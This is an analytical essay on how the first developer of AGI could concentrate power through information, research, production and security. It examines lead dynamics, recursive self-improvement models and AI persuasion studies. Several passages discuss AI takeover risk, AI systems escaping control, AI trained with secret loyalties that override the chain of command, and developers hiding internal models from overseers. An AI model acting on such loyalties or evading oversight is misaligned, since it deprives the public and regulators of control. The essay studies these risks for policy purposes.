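# How the first developer of AGI could concentrate power: information, science, production and security standards

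## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A handful of companies are trying to build one. Some researchers argue that the first developer, whether a company or a state project, could use its lead to control what people know, how fast science moves, who produces wealth and which security rules everyone else must follow. They think a very small group of people could end up making the important decisions about the future, with nobody able to check them.

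The literature on AI-driven concentration of power is young and small. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that a few dozen people were working on the subject. Most of their work consists of arguments, scenarios and definitions, with little data behind it.

### The argument in four premises

The claim needs all of the following to be true:

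1. One developer gets ahead of the others, and its lead grows. The evidence is in "What a lead in AI is and when it grows".
2. The lead gives that developer control over information, research, production and security standards. Each of these has its own section, from "Control over information" to "Control over security standards".
3. The four kinds of control reinforce one another, so that together they amount to more than four separate advantages. The test of this is in "From control of AGI to political power".
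4. Existing checks (courts, elections, regulators, rivals, the developer's own staff) do not stop the process in time. The same section deals with this, and the historical cases are in "Whether such power would be unprecedented".

Doubt about any one premise carries over to the conclusion, but the premises are not independent. A developer two years ahead would find it easier to dominate research than a developer two months ahead, and regulators trying to restrain it would be using much weaker AI systems.

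If no developer pulls ahead, the claim about the *first* developer no longer holds, but AI could still concentrate power. If AI systems replace most workers, income and bargaining power move from people who work to people who own the systems, whether one company owns them or five do.

80,000 Hours illustrates the whole process with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex automates AI research and sets off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. Rivals do the same within months. The US government, afraid of China, merges American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and a president who proposes to block an Apex merger gives up after the council's economic models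 predict collapse. By 2035 the systems of Apex and its merger partner draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see.

The story is deliberately stylised and proves nothing, but it bears on the first premise. Apex is only months ahead when the council forms, and it uses those months to install its systems where other people make decisions. A short lead might therefore be enough if the developer can use it to gain a position that outlasts the lead.

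80,000 Hours argues that the kinds of control reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, control of a government or a leading company makes it easier to gather wealth and steer information, and a public that cannot tell what is going on cannot organise against either kind of power. The profile sorts the mechanisms into power grabs, economic forces and interference with people's ability to understand events. It has no separate heading for research or security standards, so the case for including them has to come from elsewhere. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which mechanism matters most.

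There are reasons to think today's checks on power would hold, and reasons to think they would fail. People who hold power now, including voters and the press in democracies, have a lot to lose and will resist if they can see what is happening. A would-be ruler might also hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on him. But today's checks developed in a world where a ruler needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out orders and workers who pay taxes. AI could remove that need, perhaps faster than institutions can adapt.

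### What counts as AGI, and who is closest

Developers and forecasters do not mean the same thing by AGI. According to 80,000 Hours, the frontier companies are aiming for AI that is cheaper and better than people at most or all tasks. The definition above covers only intellectual work and has no condition on price. An AGI that meets only this definition could design a factory but still need people to build it, and it could be too expensive to replace many of the people it outperforms.

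The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about the full automation of labour, which sounds like almost the same event, the same group gave 2116, 69 years later.

Current systems appear to fall short of even the narrower definition. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. One institute's tasks are a small sample, but an AGI should be able to meet that standard on them.

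The *leading developer* is the company or state project whose best AI system, released or not, is the most capable at a given time. It need not stay the same, and the leader today may not be the first to reach AGI. As of December 2026 companies hold the front, and the candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the order depending on the measure:

- On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, has the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic tied at about 174.
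- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that this lead depends on running the model at its maximum setting; one setting lower, the top models are level at 62.
- On Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google had the first three places in late November and Meta the fourth. The best Chinese model, from Moonshot, came 22nd in the ranking that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduced.

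No developer is far ahead on public models, and an earlier comparison has the same pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on Epoch's index, but behind it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Unreleased models are harder to compare. OpenAI has published a chart of how well its base models predict text, where a lower score is better. Parekh reads the chart as showing a score of about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest public model, and about 0.73 for an internal model that outsiders cannot use. Each company measures this on its own data, so the scores do not show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic. Outsiders currently have no good way to know which developer is leading.

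### Power, and extreme concentration of it

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow their definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber. An actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours, even against others' resistance. The clause about resistance is the most important part of the definition because it distinguishes power from several things that resemble it.

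A company or person can have less power than their wealth, market share or influence suggests. A government may be able to tax a rich company, break it up or nationalise it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, but an export ban could close a market to either company overnight. Influence is the ability to affect what others decide. An adviser whose minister always follows the advice has a lot of influence, but may have little power if the minister refuses.

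All three can turn into power, and much of the dispute is about how easily they do so. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. Those who hold one can often use it to gain another, but this is harder than it looks. A senior police official, for example, may struggle to become rich or famous. In Mann's terms, a developer that controlled information and production would hold the ideological and economic sources. It would have no army or legal authority, and would have to get them or make them irrelevant.

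In Stead and Hobbs's definition of the extreme case, AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The definition is useful mainly because its parts can occur separately in practice. Someone may acquire power through better models, control of chips and data centres, or another asset that AI makes more effective, such as a security service. This may happen gradually, or instantly if they hack or seize an existing system. A developer could acquire power in any of these ways and never use it against anyone. It could also use that power and then lose it, as monopolists and dictators generally have.

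AI might differ most from earlier technologies in how it could entrench power. Rulers have depended on generals and senior officials, and company heads on boards and executives, any of whom could turn against them. Ordinary people could withhold their labour and cooperation. Leaders also die, and their successors change course. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken all these limits, because loyal AI systems could replace the officials, automation could replace the workers, and values built into AI systems could outlive the person who chose them.

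80,000 Hours uses a slightly different standard, in which a small group makes all of the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would be only a step towards that, because no single institution makes all of those decisions today.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Much of the debate starts from two terms used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other respects that is large enough for its holder to dominate the entire world.

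This is a very high bar. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the bar depends on the holder's situation. A technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the dominant party might have to withstand every present and future attack. A developer whose systems could wreck power grids on every continent would be extremely dangerous but might still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

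Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined the older idea, the *singleton*, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A decisive lead in AI is one way to create a singleton, because the leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that matter for its security.

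Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton, and he thinks a good singleton could solve problems that independent states cannot, such as arms races. So a singleton can exist without extreme power concentration. Extreme power concentration also seems possible without a singleton. If two AI-equipped dictatorships divided the world between them, they would disempower most people, even though no single agency would control the world.

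A bad singleton would be worse than a bad state because no independent society would exist outside it. When one country ruins itself, others may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and its neighbours provide an example for reformers. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to states to international bodies. That trend only weakly supports a final step to a singleton, since no earlier step removed all rivals.

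Someone with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the constraints that keep people from exploiting such an advantage would not restrain an artificial system. For example, people are reluctant to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. The claim here is about people who control an AI, so this reluctance might still protect everyone else, though it is unclear how far anyone should rely on it.

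### How concentrated income is now

Power is already very unequal. 80,000 Hours notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, that the three richest men together own around $1 trillion, and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than about a quarter of world output (some counts put the United States at 26%), and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in $680 billion, roughly 0.6% of the world output of $110 trillion. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from other firms, while world output counts those goods only once.

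No company's revenue has reached 1% of world output, and the leading AI developers are far below that. Parekh gives annualised revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, each less than a tenth of 1% of world output. Investors value each company at more than a trillion dollars, so they expect far higher income later. But even if world output stayed the same, either company's revenue would have to grow more than tenfold to reach 1%.

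### Three dangers that are easy to confuse

The claim is about people misusing AI systems they control. The systems do what their operators want, and the problem is what the operators want and how few of them there are.

A different danger is that AI systems escape human control and gain power for themselves. In both this case and that of a developer concentrating power, someone builds AI with superhuman abilities that overwhelm everyone else's defences. 80,000 Hours accepts that there is no clear line between the two dangers and that many scenarios would involve some of each. For example, an AI with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the people it appears to serve, would look like an escaped AI to everyone except the person it secretly served. People might also give up control willingly. In *AI #197*, thezvi describes a debate in late 2026 over such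 a "handover". Many participants opposed giving the future to AI but recognised strong pressures to do so.

The third danger is a market with too few sellers, which leads to high prices, poor service and slow innovation. Competition authorities have long experience with this problem. Three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs. This concentration is a competition problem even if none of them ever defies a government. It becomes part of the larger claim only where customers, including states, depend so heavily on a seller that it can dictate terms to them.

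The distinction matters for policy because reducing one danger can increase another. A sole developer would be under less pressure to cut corners on safety, which might lower the risk of AI escaping control, but it would also be the ideal tool for a small group that wanted to rule. Similarly, 80,000 Hours observes that government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for the officials overseeing it.

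## What a lead in AI is and when it grows

A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival may have a slightly better product or a system that the rival's system cannot resist at all, depending on how fast AI is improving at the time. Measuring leads in two ways is therefore useful. A *calendar lead* is the number of months before a rival matches what the leader has now. A *capability gap* is how much more the leader's system can do than the rival's on the same day.

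### Turning months into capability

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every T months and the rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader's capability has doubled L/T times since it was at the rival's current level, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T).

| Time to double | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
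| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

The same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. A developer three months ahead has AI about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles once a year, 1.7 times if it doubles every four months, and 8 times if it doubles every month.

The gap between the leader and a rival L months behind is the progress the leader made in the last L months, so it shrinks when progress slows. If AI improves very fast for a year and then hits a limit, a rival three months behind hits the same limit three months later, and the gap closes. A leader who wants lasting power has to use the gap before it closes.

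There is no good unit for measuring a "doubling" of capability. One candidate is software efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given quality. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill give a recent growth rate for efficiency equivalent to roughly tripling every year, or doubling every seven to eight months. At that rate, a three-month lead currently makes a developer's software about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's, and an eightfold advantage would require a lead of almost two years. But a model that takes an eighth of the computing power to train isn't eight times better at persuading voters or designing weapons, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the gain in those abilities from the gain in efficiency.

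### How long leads last at present

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, and they stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed there the longest of these, at 98 days.

This makes the leading position look less stable than it was, because Epoch counts each model separately and a company's new model often overtakes its previous one. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and the two together led for more than six months. Epoch's release dates and scores indicate that OpenAI also led from April to November 2025, with four models in a row. But Epoch counts any rise in the top estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is well within the margin of error. In June 2026 the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the uncertainty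 on each score was more than ten points wide.

A developer can stay in first place for longer than its calendar lead over the nearest rival. OpenAI was in front for seven months because it kept releasing better models, but its calendar lead seems to have been around three months for most of that time. xAI's Grok 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3 twelve weeks after o3 came out, and Google passed GPT-5 after a little over three months.

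User votes suggest a similarly small gap. In March 2026 four companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, and by the usual chess formula a 25-point difference means voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit how far ahead of everyone else a leader can be. Epoch AI estimates that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in the period to October 2025. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average difference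 in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch thinks these figures may be too low because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. A separate Epoch comparison found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months.

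Judging by public models, the leading developer is about three months ahead of its closest rival and perhaps six months ahead of anyone with enough chips to run a downloaded model. At the current pace of progress, neither lead looks large enough to let the leading developer dominate anyone.

### Why a short lead could become decisive

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, accepts in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that today's leads are small, but argues that they could still give one company enormous power. She starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already need AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and armies may need it to defend against AI-run armies.

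This is tolerable as long as several developers have systems of similar quality, because a government that distrusts one company's AI can use another's. Cotra thinks automated AI research could end this parity, because a lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in capability if AI systems speed up research enormously. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI systems match human AI researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Other AI systems might then be useless as a defence against the company's AI, and people would have to rely on that same AI for protection.

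From there she describes two ways to gain power. The company could train its AI to put the company's wishes above the chain of command and sell it to the police and the military, which would come to depend on it. Or it could keep the AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the US military.

The table above makes Cotra's central step plausible. If the doubling time falls from a year to a month, a three-month lead amounts to a factor of 8, and a shorter doubling time would give far more. Cotra acknowledges that the result depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but her essay doesn't estimate it. Her argument is therefore only as strong as the case for a very fast takeoff.

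### When AI research would speed itself up

An intelligence explosion could produce such a takeoff, but AI doing research won't necessarily cause an explosion, because good ideas get harder to find as research advances.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, described when AI progress would accelerate if computing power stayed fixed and only software improved. Suppose AI systems do all the research. If they double the quality of their software, the same chips can do twice as much research. If that doubled research effort yields more than one further doubling of software quality, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If it yields less than one, each doubling takes longer and progress slows.

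Ho and Whitfill express the same condition using a standard model from growth economics. Let A be the quality of AI software. In the fully automated case, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery and β measures how much harder discovery becomes as software improves. The returns to research are r = λ/β. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

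The exact value matters a great deal. Take β = 1 for simplicity and let the first doubling take four months:

- If r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and the eleventh takes 16 months.
- If r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time, and the eleventh takes one month. Getting there takes almost two years.
- If r = 2, each doubling takes half as long, and the third takes one month. Getting there takes six months.

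The advantage of a developer with a three-month lead would grow from 1.7 to 8 in either of the last two cases. But governments and rivals would have almost two years to notice if r = 1.2, and six months if r = 2.

In the last case, the model implies infinite progress in less than a year, because four months, two months, one month and so on add up to only eight months. This is a reason to be cautious about the model. Ho and Whitfill object that it puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. However many AI researchers are available, they have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists also built the model for whole economies, where inputs grow by a few per cent a year, but here it has to describe inputs that grow by orders of magnitude.

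A value of r below 1 wouldn't rule out Cotra's scenario either. A company that automated its research would gain a very large number of researchers at once, and progress could speed up sharply before slowing. A company a few months ahead might get most of the benefit before its rivals automated their own research.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. Ho and Whitfill first estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was very large.

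They then tried again with data on OpenAI since late 2022. In natural logarithms, spending on computing power grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by about 0.85, and software efficiency by about 1.1. They gave computing power a weight of two thirds in research and staff a weight of one third. Dividing the growth in software efficiency by the weighted growth of the inputs gives r ≈ 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

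Both methods have serious flaws, which Ho and Whitfill discuss. The count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. The OpenAI data leave out academic research that OpenAI learned from. Academic research probably grew more slowly than research in the laboratories, so including it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software efficiency grew at a constant rate, and the evidence for that is weak.

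The most important disagreement is about computing power. AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and better software doesn't increase the number of chips. If thinking can partly replace experiments, in the way a common economic formula assumes, Ho and Whitfill's figures imply dividing r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. If experiments are strictly necessary and computing power doesn't grow, there is no explosion at any value of r.

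But computing power need not stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) added a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors produced explosive growth within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not change this if automation advanced fast enough. Six years is long compared with the leads in question, though, and one company would find it hard to keep a broad economic boom to itself.

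*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines several such loops. It uses the elasticity of each step, which is the percentage by which output rises when input rises by 1%, and multiplies the elasticities around a loop. If AI that is 1% better sped up research by 0.5%, and 1% more research made AI 1.2% better, the product would be 0.6, and each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. The paper roughly estimates that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

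This is the most useful recent estimate, but it isn't independent of the others. Whitfill co-wrote this paper and the Epoch article, and Basil Halperin co-wrote this paper and the one with Davidson. A small group of economists is working with much the same scarce data.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems might become much better at tests of AI research without becoming much better at other valuable work. Their developer would then have a large lead on the tests it follows most closely, but might have little it could use against a government.

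### What AI already does in AI research

AI systems do a growing share of the work inside the leading companies. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure.

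AI has sped up research much less than you would expect from these shares. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the company also reported no sustained doubling.

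The Next Web's report explains part of the difference. As Claude wrote more code, human review of that code became the bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. The gain could become much larger once AI also does the other half, so a modest speed-up today does not show that the speed-up from full automation would also be modest.

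Even if the pace of software progress truly doubled, the balance between companies would not change very much. If software efficiency doubled every four months instead of every seven or eight, a three-month lead would make the leader's software about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's, instead of 1.3 times. Progress at the frontier sped up when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) came out in September 2024, but it has not accelerated further. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has since risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. The index has no natural unit, so progress could still be accelerating on another measure.

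Some critics expect this to continue. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* agrees that models will become central to AI development but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding computing power and AI agents also adds waste and repetition. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the bottlenecks are part of how research works and won't disappear when model development speeds up.

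People closer to the laboratories tend to expect faster progress. In the summer of 2026, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement on pacing automated AI development. It said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research and that the resulting acceleration was hard to predict, according to Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of current training methods who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. He expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Christiano and Wiblin present this as a view many experts share, and place the speed-up in 2027 and 2028.

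These people have seen systems that outsiders have not, which is a reason to take them seriously, but many of them have a stake in companies whose value depends on fast progress. Christiano's subject was AI systems escaping human control, and we can't infer from a general speed-up alone whether one company would pull ahead.

The evidence so far is consistent with AI helping research a good deal without yet producing an explosion. It is weak evidence about what would happen after full automation, because nobody has automated the whole research process. I would not treat either an explosion or the lack of one as the default.

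### What closes a gap

In the table, the rival stays a fixed number of months behind. In practice, several things help rivals narrow the gap, but most would help less in an intelligence explosion.

Publication is the most obvious way ideas spread between AI companies. Researchers read other companies' papers, and Ho and Whitfill note that academic work often inspired OpenAI's. But they also mention that outside ideas may be less useful at the frontier because nobody has tested them at that scale. A leader can also stop publishing, though rivals may still learn something just from knowing that a method works.

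Staff who change employers take knowledge that never appears in papers, including which experiments failed. Passing on this knowledge takes months of recruitment and work at the new company. If AI systems made most of the discoveries, each employee would know a smaller part of what the company knew.

A rival can also send the leader's model a large number of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. This often costs much less than developing the abilities from scratch, but it requires access to the leader's model. A developer can prevent such copying of its best system entirely by keeping that system inside the company.

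A model can be stolen even if its developer only uses it internally. A thief who copies the trained parameters and has enough chips to run the model gets the leader's system as it was that day, but may lack the data, methods or people to build the next version. If the leader's capability doubled every month, a stolen model that the thief did not improve would be a factor of 8 behind after three months.

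How much these channels narrow a lead depends on how fast they are compared with the doubling time. If copying an idea takes two months, the copier is a factor of 4 behind when capability doubles every month, but only slightly behind when it doubles once a year. A leader might also use its better AI to improve its own security, which would make theft harder as the gap grew.

### What hides a gap

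*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not outsiders can use it. It can hide the size of a lead because outsiders compare the models they can test. If the leader waits six months before release and its rival releases at once, a public lead of one month means a real lead of seven. If both wait six months, the public comparison gives the correct lead but understates how advanced both companies are.

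Internal use can widen a developer's lead as well as hide it, because the unreleased model can help build its successor while rivals work with older tools. Ho and Whitfill warn that companies might put more effort into automating AI research than into automating the wider economy, so progress could accelerate before most of the world knew about it.

Technologik gives the main reason to doubt that companies would hold back their best models for long: they have strong incentives to get their systems adopted across the economy. A company that hid its best model would lose revenue while its costs kept rising, and customers might move to a rival. This is a strong reason to doubt a delay of years but a much weaker reason to doubt a delay of a few months, which is all a fast explosion would need.

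### Would compulsory sale work?

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. Governments, rivals and security researchers would then have the same model as the leader's own staff, and could use it to defend themselves. Rivals could also train on its outputs, which would shorten the calendar lead.

The rule would help most against a company that secretly ran a model far better than anything on the market. It would do less about other advantages:

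- The leader would keep the trained parameters and the knowledge of how it made them. It could also run far more copies than any customer could afford.
- A company could obey the rule on paper and set a price that nobody would pay. It could also sell a version with strict safeguards while its staff used one without them.
- Companies produce many unfinished versions during training, and the rule would have to say when using one of them counts as using a model.
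- The rule covers buyers with harmful plans too. A model that finds serious software flaws would be dangerous in their hands, and the case for withholding it belongs to "Control over security standards".

Cotra adds that a third party would have to verify compliance, since only the company knows what it runs internally.

Rapid progress causes a further problem. Suppose it takes two months to test a model and prepare it for customers. If capability doubles every month, a company that obeyed the rule would have to wait two months before its own researchers could use each new model. This delay would slow the explosion considerably, which some people would consider the rule's best feature, but it would also give the company a strong reason to cheat.

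A weaker version seems more workable to me. A company could give early access to a regulator and a set of vetted outside users, and tell the public roughly how capable its internal models are. Rivals would still be behind, but the company couldn't build a large gap without anyone noticing.

### Would it be safer to keep developers level?

Another way to stop one developer from dominating is to make sure that several always have similar capabilities. Cotra considers this but objects that a tighter race leaves developers less slack for work on keeping AI under control, and that such a precise balance is hard to engineer.

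The first objection is strong, and a simple calculation strengthens it. Suppose AI capability doubles every T months. If a company stops for a month to do safety work and its rivals carry on, its capability relative to theirs falls by a factor of 2^(1/T). That is a loss of about 6% if capability doubles once a year, and half if it doubles every month. A company that pauses alone therefore loses the most ground when caution matters most. Christiano thinks that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even. He says this is a personal judgement, but even a much lower chance would make a close race very dangerous.

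A large lead does not guarantee caution, however. A leader three months ahead of its rival could spend three months on safety without falling behind. It could also use that time to extend its lead, and the more it wanted power, the more likely it would be to do so.

The same conflict exists between countries. Import AI (2026) lists extending the American lead among policy ideas for automated AI research, so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. The US government could in principle do this while keeping several American companies level with each other, but those companies would still be racing one another.

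Coordination would remove much of the conflict, because if every developer stops for the same month, their relative positions stay the same whatever the doubling time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has proposed a verifiable mechanism for slowing or pausing development at several laboratories in several countries, because a company that paused alone would only change who was in front. Developers and governments would have to check what each company was running internally, and a company close to automating its research would gain a great deal by hiding what it was running.

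## Control over information

A developer that hides what it is running controls information that rivals and governments need. The broader claim is that the leading developer could control much of what everyone else knows. *Control over information flows* means the ability to decide what many people see, believe or can check. Newspapers, broadcasters and search engines have some of this control. An AI assistant could give its owner more, because it writes the answers, can respond to the reader's objections and can keep a record of the conversation.

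### Four forms of control

The developer of an AI assistant can select what goes into each answer, and this is harder to detect than selection by a search engine or a broadcaster. If someone asks an assistant whether a proposed AI law is sensible, it composes a single answer, and a reader who never sees the best objection to the law cannot tell that anything is missing. A search engine company can push a page down the list of results, but the page is still there. A broadcaster can leave out a viewpoint altogether, but it sends the same programme to everyone, so critics can record it and complain. An assistant may give the next person a different answer, so critics have no single version to point to.

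A developer can also use an assistant to persuade people. Unlike a television advert or a list of search results, an assistant can answer each objection as it comes up, in millions of conversations at once.

A developer can observe users through what they tell its assistant. People give assistants whole drafts, contracts and plans, whereas a search engine gets a few words per query and a broadcaster learns little more than how many people watched. A developer willing to read these documents could learn which story a newspaper was about to publish, or which parts of a bill worried a minister's advisers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argued that this kind of advantage compounds, because organisations with a lot of data, such as Google, OpenAI and the US government, can use it to train better models and work out facts that others can't.

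Finally, a developer can conceal its own capabilities and still benefit from them. It can use an unreleased model for research that it doesn't publish, or to write arguments that nobody knows came from an AI. 80,000 Hours notes that people seeking power would have good reasons to hide such activity. Even an honest company might find it hard to explain what its systems can do without leaking sensitive details.

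80,000 Hours describes three routes to concentrated power and says the least studied is interfering with people's understanding of events. Most of the evidence is about persuasion, with some on selection and very little on observation or concealment.

### What makes AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversation accounted for a large part of this effect. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a discussion than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more.

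Bigger models were only slightly better at persuading people. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial phase. The researchers also built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the user, and had the AI send the most promising of at least twelve replies. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

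These results weaken the case that the leading AI developer would also lead in persuasion. If a small model that anyone can download persuades as well as a frontier model, a lead in capability adds little persuasive power, unless much more advanced AI can persuade in ways that current models can't. The results also weaken the common fear that observing people would make AI much better at persuading them. Giving the models personal information about the user, or training them on it, increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

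A developer with a popular assistant might still have an advantage in training. The model that chose the replies was trained on 56,283 conversations, and such a developer has far more. But most of its users don't rate their opinions before and after a conversation, so the developer would need another way to tell which conversations had changed people's minds.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Each participant talked to a randomly assigned AI or human persuader without being told which it was. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about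 a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

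The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

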